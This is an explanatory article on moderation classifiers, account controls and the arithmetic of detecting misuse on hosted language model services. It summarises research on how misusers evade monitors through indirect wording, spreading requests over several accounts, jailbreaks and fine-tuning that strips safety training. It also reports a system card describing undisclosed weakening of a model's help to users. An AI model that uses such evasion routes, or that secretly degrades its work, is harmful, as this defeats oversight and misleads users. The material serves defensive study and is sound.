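# Content moderation and access controls on language model services

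## What moderation and access controls do

Most people who use a large language model reach it through a hosted service. The model runs on the provider's computers, and users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Every request and answer passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can moderate content by checking both against its rules. It can also control access by deciding who may open an account, what that account may use, and when to withdraw access. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, do both on a large scale.

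The moderation layer is the software around the model that does the checking. Its main component is the classifier, a second model that scores how likely text is to break a given rule. A provider can enforce these controls only while it keeps the model to itself. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy. Users of such a copy can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code, according to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview written for the research organisation GovAI when GPT-4 was current.

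The hardest design choice is when to intervene. A provider can block an answer before anyone reads it, but this also blocks some harmless answers. Or it can let the answer through and deal with the user later, when it knows more but the user already has the answer. The controls also change the service for people who have done nothing wrong, for instance when a filter switches them to a weaker model without telling them.

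### Acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy lists what users may not do with a model and how the developer may respond if they try. It binds users through the terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited disinformation, and the same number prohibited harassment. Twenty-one named harm to children, and only seven named weapons. The low counts may understate what the policies cover, because Klyman counted a policy as containing a prohibition only where the wording was nearly identical. A general ban on illegal activity, for example, would not count as a ban on weapons. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

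An acceptable use policy governs how people use a model, while what Klyman calls a model behaviour policy governs how the model itself behaves. The two can differ. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate something rude. A request can also trigger a safeguard without violating the acceptable use policy, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

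Providers have considerable discretion over enforcement. Anthropic may warn users, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, "if we suspect that you may have violated" its policy. An older version said "if we learn that you have violated" it. The current version, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, requires only suspicion, which suits enforcement that relies on probabilities from classifiers. Chinese law removes some of this discretion. Klyman points to rules adopted in 2023 that require providers to respond to illegal use with warnings, limited functions or an end to service.

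### Moderation classifiers since 2022

No company can have people read every conversation, so enforcement depends on automatic classifiers. Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described an early one in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). It scored a passage for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and OpenAI offered it to developers as a free service. Much of the work went into finding training examples, because harmful text is rare in real traffic.

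The following year Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It classified user requests and model answers as separate tasks. It also took the list of forbidden categories as part of its input, so a developer could supply a different list without retraining the classifier.

Later tools went further in that direction. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI published in October 2025, is given a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. This approach is more flexible, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better, and the reasoning takes time and computing power that a live service may not have.

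The categories have also changed. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the current developer guide from the French company Mistral, lists eleven. Sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, and self-harm carry over from 2022. Newer categories cover dangerous behaviour, crime and personal information. Three more cover tailored medical, financial and legal advice, which is often harmless but which a business may not want its chatbot to give. The eleventh is jailbreaking, which is prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Unlike the others, it concerns an attack on the system, whatever the subject of the conversation.

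A developer can attach this classifier to a request, set a cut-off for each category, and have Mistral return an error instead of an answer when the request exceeds one. These guardrails check only the request. The developer can also choose whether to block the request if the classifier fails, or let it through and risk a harmful answer.

### Thresholds and errors

A classifier produces a score, and someone must set the threshold above which that score counts as a flag. In one of Mistral's sample responses, a request scores 0.3 for sexual content against a threshold of 0.1, and the service blocks it. Its self-harm score of 0.05 would have passed. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The table shows both rates for an invented test on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

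| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 200) | Detection rate | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 60% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 85% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 194 | 97% | 150 | 15% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 24 more harmful requests but also stops 120 more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the provider needs a better classifier.

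Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. In a guide for developers, OpenAI suggests that a creative-writing platform might set higher thresholds for some sensitive topics and accept that more doubtful material gets through. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with strong hacking skills, Anthropic instead widened its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block because they resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic aims to allow debugging and log analysis and to block ransomware and exploit development. It also blocks a large fraction of requests that fall in between, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, though it concedes that such work tends to be defensive.

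Measuring either rate requires cases already labelled as harmful or harmless. Live traffic is unlabelled, so a provider can more easily measure the production refusal rate, which is the share of all real traffic that a safeguard blocks, rightly or wrongly. The share of traffic blocked by mistake cannot exceed this rate, but the rate does not measure how much harmful traffic got through.

### The path of a request

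A request to a hosted model can pass through six stages, though few requests go through all of them. At later stages, the provider has more evidence but is less able to prevent the harm.

| Stage | Material examined | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and eligibility | Age, identity, location, phone number | Refuse or disable the account, demand documents, limit features |
| Request classifier | One message or the conversation so far | Block, add instructions, fall back to a weaker model, run a further check |
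| The model's trained refusal | The conversation so far | Refuse, answer in part, redirect, end the chat |
| Answer checks | The answer, often with its request | Delay, stop, show a notice instead |
| Offline monitoring | Stored conversations, account history, patterns across accounts | Refer to human reviewers, improve the classifiers |
| Account action and appeal | Flags, their context and the account's history | Warn, tighten filters, throttle, pause, suspend, ban, report to authorities, reinstate |

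Eligibility checks can cover a user's age and phone number. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the service is for adults only, and users confirm their age when they set up an account. If later signals suggest that a user is a minor, Anthropic disables the account until the user verifies their age through Yoti, an outside firm, with a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result. OpenAI predicts users' ages and can respond by adding safeguards and limiting some features. Anthropic also rejects a phone number that someone has already used to verify a different account.

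Anthropic may require a government photo ID and a live selfie before it opens certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Providers can use such checks to loosen restrictions as well as enforce them. Under trusted access, they apply lighter safeguards or offer stronger models to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

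Individual offenders are harder to block on an API, because one company's account may serve thousands of people whom the provider cannot tell apart. OpenAI's *Safety checks* therefore recommends that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request, a stable code for each end user that reveals no personal information. Developers may leave it out, but OpenAI then has a harder time blocking one offender without blocking the whole organisation. Anthropic also makes such identifiers optional.

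Several classifiers can run on a request at the same time, each checking for a different harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned for the task. To find known images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic instead compares a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image with a database of hashes. This works well for catalogued material but cannot find new images.

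A service can respond to a flag without blocking the request. When someone seems to be producing spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the model's answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the conversation. With Fable 5, Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to a less capable model, which is called fallback.

Moderation checks can delay replies. To reduce the wait, OpenAI's sample code for developers starts the classifier and the main model together, then discards the reply if the classifier raises a flag. The developer may still pay for the discarded reply. The code includes two test sentences, "I would kill for a cup of coffee", which should pass, and a request for ways to hurt people, which should not. Providers can save money with a cascade, in which a cheap check on all traffic passes only suspicious cases to a costlier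 one. The cheap check may be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations.

The model is itself a safeguard because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This training used to teach the model either to comply or to refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which give as much help as the rules allow, and reported that they made the model safer and more helpful than refusal training had. Models still fail to refuse some harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a determined attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and offline detection, and has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts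 it considers higher risk.

Some Claude models can also end a chat. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, for use in extreme cases after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed. It is a weak control on misuse because the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Answers need their own checks because an innocent request can produce a forbidden answer. In OpenAI's sample code, a request to describe a scene from a violent film passes the input check, but the model's description fails the output check. An exchange classifier evaluates the request and answer together, which helps when neither looks bad alone.

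Most services stream their answers, showing the text as the model generates it. A check that fires partway through can cut the answer off, but the user keeps what has already appeared. OpenAI may instead hold back the stream for a suspicious user until extra checks finish, so that the user sees none of an answer that fails them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains the wait to users and says that the notice alone does not mean OpenAI has found a violation.

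Checks made after a response is delivered can take longer. In 2025 Anthropic was using more powerful classifiers offline than in real time to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. It also summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation. This is necessary for detecting misuse such as influence operations, because each requested post may look like ordinary political writing and only the whole series reveals the operation. Anthropic's investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity and follow hacker forums.

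All of this depends on stored conversations, which some business customers refuse to allow. A provider that can keep less data has to make more decisions immediately. For organisations whose data it does not retain, OpenAI adds blocks on individual cybersecurity requests, which can take effect partway through a streamed answer. Anthropic has tried a compromise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported in September 2026 that companies can hold the data for misuse detection in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys.

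People as well as software determine what happens to a flagged account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. The mildest sanction is a warning, which OpenAI distinguishes from a suspension. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* also describes applying more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break the rules, and removing those filters after a period of good conduct. Users may not notice the added filters, which correspond to a lower threshold in the table of error rates.

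OpenAI's process for API customers is more mechanical. It sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. When OpenAI is highly confident that one end user has broken the rules, it blocks that user's identifier. It says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, although the system otherwise allows for mistakes.

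OpenAI can extend a ChatGPT ban to the user's other accounts and block attempts to open new ones. It reports apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for these reports, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal bans at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and it lets them delete the account or export their data, sometimes with restrictions. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and a member in good standing can then ask for a review.

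### Proactive and reactive enforcement

Many of these sanctions come from social media. The legal scholar Eric Goldman sorted platforms' remedies into actions on content, accounts, visibility and money, plus a remaining group that includes police reports. TSPA, the professional association of trust-and-safety staff, uses this scheme in its teaching. Reduced visibility and lost earnings mean little in a private chat, where there is no audience and users earn nothing. Unlike a forum, a language model service can also act before the content exists, by changing what the model will write.

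Language model services also adopted the terms "proactive" and "reactive", which cause confusion. Trust-and-safety staff use them mainly to describe who starts the detection. Enforcement is reactive if a user or another outsider reports something, and proactive if the company goes looking for it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows this usage by pairing proactive detection systems with reactive user reporting. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* does too, listing "proactive detection" and "user reports" as separate methods.

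The trust-and-safety sense of "proactive" makes sense for a public forum, where strangers read a post and complain. In a chat with a model, the only person present is often the one breaking the rules. TSPA notes the same difficulty with private groups that trade drugs, whose members are unlikely to report one another. Nearly all detection on a chatbot is therefore proactive in this sense, so the term does little to distinguish one detection method from another.

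Timing distinguishes more cases, so from here on "proactive" enforcement means acting before an answer is delivered or access is granted, and "reactive" enforcement means acting after an exchange, based on flags, reports or investigations. Clifford makes nearly the same distinction between preventative techniques and "monitoring-based restrictions". Trust-and-safety staff use the terms differently. If a classifier finds malware in last week's stored conversations and the provider bans the account, they would call the ban proactive because nobody complained, but by timing it is reactive because the user has had the malware for a week.

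A ban comes too late to stop the exchange that prompted it, but it can stop the user's later requests. Its value depends on whether causing the harm takes one answer or many, and on how easily the user can return under another name.

### Three senses of integrity

The integrity of a deployed model can refer to any of three properties, and a control that protects one can damage another.

Security researchers usually focus on whether the model keeps to its rules under attack. Trained refusal and classifiers affect this most directly. Offline monitoring finds jailbreaks that worked so that the provider can block them, and account bans stop attackers from experimenting further. Anthropic's Usage Policy supports these measures by forbidding jailbreaks that Anthropic has not authorised in advance.

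Customers also want to know whether they are getting the model they were promised. The moderation layer puts this at risk, because added instructions, fallback to another model and stricter behaviour for suspect accounts all change what the customer receives. The remedy is mostly disclosure, since a user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison drew attention to a passage in the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic's published document on the model's behaviour and safeguards. The passage described measures that limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. These measures would not be visible to users, and the model would not fall back to another one. A researcher could have received deliberately weakened help and taken it for the best the model could do. Anthropic later revised the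 card to say that these safeguards were no longer different in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards.

The remaining sense is whether outsiders can copy or alter the model through use. They can copy it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's policy forbids this without authorisation. Request classifiers are little help against distillation, because each question may be ordinary and only the volume and pattern suspicious, so providers have to rely mainly on identity checks, limits on multiple accounts and offline monitoring. Outsiders alter a model mainly through fine-tuning, which is further training that some providers let customers do on their own data. Fine-tuning can undo a model's trained refusals. Clifford cites a study that reversed the safety training of several downloadable Llama models for under $200. On a hosted service, the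 provider can still inspect the fine-tuned model, and OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models as well as on its own.

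## The arithmetic of blocking requests and banning accounts

Almost all requests to a language model service are harmless, so a single flag is weak evidence that a request is harmful. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful requests flags 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless requests. Only 9 of its roughly 509 flags are correct, fewer than one in fifty.

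In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives:

share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds one correct flag in the example, while halving the false positive rate removes 250 wrong ones. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also what limits software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

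Measurements on AI systems show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector would rank a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Accuracy also depended on the kind of harmless case. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct when the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% were when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A false positive rate measured on everyday chat is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier will wrongly flag security professionals.

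A false positive rate also needs a unit. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe built at the company Reflection AI. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages when they set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Flagging one harmless session in twenty would be a lot on a public service, and the researchers warn that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. But they set the threshold on deliberately difficult harmless sessions, so ordinary ones should trigger the probe less often.

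The effect of the 500 false flags depends on how the provider responds to flags. If it blocks the flagged requests, up to 500 people lose one answer each, and many can rephrase. If it has staff review the flags, they have to read 509 exchanges. If it bans every flagged user, it may remove about 56 innocent people for each misuser, so a flag that justifies a block or a review can be far too weak to justify a ban.

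### The 100-request argument

Reactive enforcement can work with a much weaker classifier if the harm takes many requests. The argument comes from an online exchange about adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. O'Gara (2023) called for more research on it in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment that a company could manage without better robustness if it could monitor and ban its users. He published a fuller version, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, on 16 January 2024.

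Greenblatt considers a small group of non-experts who want to build a biological weapon and need many hours of advice. He expects this to take hundreds or thousands of requests, but uses 100 for simplicity. The company can afford to have experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. Because misuse is rare, nearly all of these will be harmless, so the false positive rate is about 0.1%. If monitoring at this setting catches any one harmful request from a skilled adversary only 5% of the time, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The company therefore has a 99.4% chance of catching the group before the project is finished.

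The rest of the plan is meant to ensure that detecting an attacker once is enough to stop them. Users of the biology model would show a passport, which would make it difficult to open a second account and possible to prosecute attackers. Several different monitors would check the traffic, and the company would ban anyone its reviewers found attempting bioterrorism or a jailbreak. The bans would also keep attackers from experimenting. To test the system, Redwood Research proposes hiring biologists and language model experts to attack it. They should be unable to get through about 50 varied bioterrorism requests without a very high chance of detection.

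Shorter projects are much harder to catch:

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of at least one detection, at 5% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Even 5% overstates the protection against the one-request project, because the user already has the answer when the reviewer reads it. Greenblatt acknowledges in a footnote that 1 to 30 requests might be dangerous if a model occasionally gave very good answers, for instance by suggesting a strong overall approach. He doubts that this kind of help matters much for bioterrorism, but says the disagreement might depend on it.

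### When detections are not independent

Multiplying 0.95 by itself 100 times assumes that the chance of detecting each request is independent of the others. But someone who finds a wording that evades the monitors will use it again. Suppose that half of all misusers have found such a wording, so that the company detects only 0.1% of their requests, the same rate at which it flags harmless ones. If it detects 9.9% of the other half's requests, the average is still 5%. Over 100 requests, however, the company now catches fewer than one in ten of the misusers who have the wording and almost all of the others, or about 55% overall instead of 99.4%.

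There is some evidence that evasion works like this. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Indirect wording also hid the requests from the monitors. Of 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which makes it less likely that several different monitors will cover each other's gaps. Karne compared monitors on single requests and did not follow one user over time, but a person who phrases one request indirectly can easily do the same with the next 99.

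The share of misuse caught could also be lower than the 5% Greenblatt assumes. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless chats, the four text classifiers in Karne's main comparison caught between 4% and 55% of the indirect requests that the model answered. The 4% result came at a false positive rate ten times as high as Greenblatt's, and without anyone trying to defeat those particular classifiers.

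The risk also grows with the number of groups trying. If 200 groups each attempt a 100-request project, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finishes, even if detections are fully independent. Redwood Research proposes a tripwire, under which the company closes its biology service or makes its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into suspected weapon-building with its models are open at once. This works if the people caught are a fair sample of those trying. If one group has a method that the monitors consistently miss, the company can't detect it by counting investigations.

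### Slow reviews and early harm

The 99.4% figure also depends on someone acting on a flag at once. If a user sends ten harmful requests a day and finishes on the tenth day, a three-day review time means that flags on the last 30 requests come too late, and the chance of stopping the project falls to 97%. With an eight-day review time, it falls to 64%. A script can send all 100 requests within an hour, too fast for almost any human review. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, a pause does less harm than a ban, though it still interrupts the user's work.

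How much delay is tolerable depends on how long the harm takes to prepare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer might argue that the risk from its model stays below a chosen limit. It considers a novice who needs at least two weeks to attempt a large-scale harm. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak (a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on any question) appears after release. The risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. These numbers come from example settings in what the paper calls a toy model. According to the paper, a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and it leaves open how to handle such fast threats.

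Greenblatt's calculation also treats the first 99 answers as worthless without the hundredth. This may be roughly true of a weapon that works only when complete, but it is false for fraud, where any single phishing email can deceive someone. At a 5% detection rate, a user gets an average of 19 undetected answers before the first detection. If each answer does harm on its own, the provider should care more about those 19 answers than about the 99.4% chance of detecting the user at least once in 100 requests.

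### False flags on innocent accounts

Small error rates also add up for honest users. At a 0.1% false positive rate, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of being flagged at least once. In Redwood Research's plan, a flag leads only to a person reading the request, so the main harm to this user is a loss of privacy. If the provider automatically banned people on the first flag, it would lose most of its regular customers.

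The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags. The table compares this innocent user with Greenblatt's misuser, and assumes that flags are independent.

| Flags required before action | Innocent user, 1,000 requests at 0.1% | Misuser, 100 requests at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% |

Requiring five flags cuts the risk to an innocent user to about 0.4%, but it lets almost half of the misusers finish. Requiring only two or three seems a better balance only if we ignore how rare misusers are. Among a million such customers, even the five-flag rule catches about 3,700 innocent users, and if there are ten misusers, it catches five or six of them. A provider therefore still needs someone to read the conversations before it closes accounts.

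Flags are not independent for innocent users either, and in their case this makes the rule harsher. A virologist's ordinary work resembles the work the classifier is meant to detect. If 1% of her requests trigger a flag instead of 0.1%, she has a 97% chance of reaching five flags in 1,000 requests, which is higher than the misuser's chance.

Social media companies have dealt with repeated flags for longer than language model providers have. YouTube removes a channel after three strikes within 90 days, according to *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025). The time limit keeps long-standing users from being banned for occasional mistakes, but it also lets patient misusers avoid a ban by spacing out their violations. Wilson and colleagues, who work at Meta, mainly argue that providers have more choices than allowing and banning. For example, a login page can send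 suspicious visitors through an extra check that an honest person passes in seconds.

Wilson and colleagues built a system that predicts the effect of each available action and picks the one with the best balance between abuse and inconvenience. Compared with hand-written rules, it reduced automated data collection by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no negative effect on their measures of harmless use. They attribute the gap to how mature each site's existing system was. Automated collection is common and easy to count, so the system could learn from its mistakes. A provider has almost no outcomes to learn from when the harm is a rare attempt to build a weapon. Milder actions still make sense in that case, because a warning or a pause does less damage than a ban when the flag is wrong.

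### Spreading requests over several accounts

A rule that counts flags depends on the provider knowing which requests come from the same person. Suppose a misuser divides 100 requests equally among ten accounts that the provider cannot connect. If one detection is enough for a ban, each account has a 40% chance of detection, so the misuser can expect to lose four of the ten. If the provider requires five flags, the chance that even one account reaches that number is below 0.1%, compared with 56% when all the requests came from one account.

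The misuser can also use accounts one after another. The provider can expect to detect five of the 100 requests, so the misuser would be banned about five times before finishing the project. Whether this deters anyone depends on how much trouble it is to open a new account. Clymer and colleagues measure bans as lost time. In their proposed test, the people attacking the safeguards keep their accounts, but the testers tell them when they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their score. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the provider's identity checks.

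These penalties add to the time a whole project takes. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past them. A project that used to take r/Q days now takes r/Q + E(r) days for the same chance of success. If 100 requests would have taken ten days and each of five bans adds two more, the project takes 20 days. The safeguard works to the extent that people give up before then. If a new account took only two minutes to open, the same five bans would add ten minutes and hardly anyone would give up, so bans depend on identity checks to be effective.

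A business that sends a million harmless requests through one shared API account would collect about 1,000 false flags at a 0.1% false positive rate. Any fixed limit on flags would eventually cut the business off, unless its requests carried a safety identifier for each end user.

### When lost legitimate use is worth it

Blocking needs a different calculation, because it takes something from legitimate users every time it errs. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

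Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (detection rate / false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (In their prose Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness the other way up, but the equation is the version that fits their argument.)

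With the numbers from the start of this section, there are 10 misuses for every 999,990 legitimate uses, and the detection rate is 1,800 times the false positive rate. If every block fully stops the request, blocking prevents 0.018 misuses for each legitimate use it prevents. Blocking therefore does more good than harm if the average misuse does more than about 56 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Helping with a weapon easily does that much harm, but writing an insulting poem probably does not. If half of the blocked misusers succeed by rephrasing, the threshold doubles to 111. It falls again if legitimate users can also rephrase, or can get a useful answer from a fallback model.

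The main objection to restricting what people can do with a model, which Anderljung and Hazell raise themselves, is that the provider has to decide too early. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation. A question about the best ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from someone hired to defend it. Someone who acts later can see what the user did with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell note that law enforcement mostly works this way, by punishing crimes after they happen.

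They reply that society already makes exceptions when acting later would not be enough. International treaties restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons, and states try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because there is little defence once someone uses one. They conclude that restricting a capability makes most sense when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and legitimate use suffers little. Severe harm also justifies spending more on a better-targeted restriction, even when the legitimate uses are worth more in total.

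Two of Anderljung and Hazell's cases give different results on this test. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting that made a drug-discovery program avoid toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. A hosted version could withhold results above a set level of toxicity, with little loss to most drug designers, and make exceptions for approved researchers working on countermeasures. Blocking is less suitable for phishing emails written for a particular victim, because they look like ordinary marketing or office correspondence. For these, Anderljung and Hazell favour logging suspicious requests and investigating users who consistently produce such text.

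Exceptions for approved researchers raise the Targetedness Ratio because they let through the people a filter would most often stop by mistake. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends verified access for powerful biological models for this reason. It also warns that removing dangerous material from a model's training data is no longer enough, because coding agents can help people train some of the missing ability back in. That weakens another part of Redwood Research's plan, which would have removed biology data from the company's general model.

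### Which harms to block and which to pursue later

Blocking suits harms that are severe, quick and hard to undo, especially if one or a few answers are enough to cause them. A provider that can detect only 5% of such requests has no good way to respond after the fact. It needs a much better classifier, and it must also either accept more false positives or limit the capability to verified users.

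Acting later suits harms that build up over many requests, each of which looks innocent on its own, and that can still be remedied afterward. Spam campaigns and influence operations fit this description, and their first few posts do limited damage.

Many cases call for both human review and blocking, and the two can use different thresholds. Redwood Research suggests that a company might have people read the most suspicious 0.2% of biology requests while refusing the top 2% or sending them to a weaker model. For a million requests, that means 2,000 reviews and 20,000 refusals or reroutings. However, attackers can infer from a refusal that they were detected, then reword the request and try again. Flagging the request silently avoids this, but the attacker still gets an answer.

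Cybercrime now looks like a weaker case for later action than it did in 2024. That year, Redwood Research reasoned that tens of thousands of people might already hack for a living, so models would add to the damage mainly by making that labour cheaper. The damage might then stay below $100 million as long as fewer than 100,000 criminal requests got through, a much looser limit than for biology. This reasoning assumed that models were not far better than human hackers. Alfano and colleagues report that in October 2026 models found critical vulnerabilities in widely used software and that cyberattacks increased.

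An agent can carry out a long series of actions from one instruction, so a project that once took 100 requests may now take one. The monitor still has many chances to detect misuse because it can check every step, but the whole series may be over in minutes, before any reviewer has opened the file. Alfano and colleagues therefore designed their probe to score every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), so that software can intervene while the agent is still working.

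## How moderation classifiers compare on test sets

The calculations above assumed detection rates and false positive rates. Researchers estimate these rates by running classifiers on labelled test sets. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers this way, and also recorded how long each system took and what it cost. None of the three researchers sells moderation tools. An earlier ranking that measured speed came from a company that sells them, and that company's products led most of the categories.

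### Single requests and answers

The request test has 1,400 prompts. Of these, 300 are harmless everyday requests and 1,100 are harmful, with 100 in each of 11 categories that range from weapons of mass destruction and hacking to plagiarism and spam. For most categories, the researchers wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt, and the team kept only clear cases.

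The generated prompts distorted the first results. Mistral's small model ministral-3b caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat the other systems by a wide margin, probably because the prompts were in the style of a related model. After the researchers paraphrased the generated prompts, its score fell to 94%, and the other systems' scores changed little.

The researchers ran 24 systems on the request test, nearly all of them five times. Fifteen were specialised classifiers trained for moderation, and the other nine were general models told to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. A separate test of 23 systems used 1,300 request-and-answer pairs, 1,000 of them harmful. The table shows nine of the systems.

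| System | Type | Requests: detection | Requests: false positives | Seconds per request | Cost of 1,400 requests | Answers: detection | Answers: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.18 | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.09 | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| ministral-3b | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.04 | 96.1% | 6.9% |
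| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.69 | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.07 | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 | $0.15 | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.03 | 18.0% | 0.0% |

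The best specialised classifiers and the best general models caught about the same share of harmful text, with no statistically significant difference between the two kinds. The specialised ones were about five times faster at the median, which matters when a user is waiting for the check. Cost depended more on how the system was run. Qwen3Guard's cost of $0.18 is based on the assumption that a graphics processor handles one request at a time. The same test cost less than a cent when the researchers sent requests in large batches to a cheaper processor.

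Performance depends more on the particular classifier than on its type. Specialised systems caught between 18% and 95% of harmful requests, and two of the best known, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's free service, missed more than a quarter.

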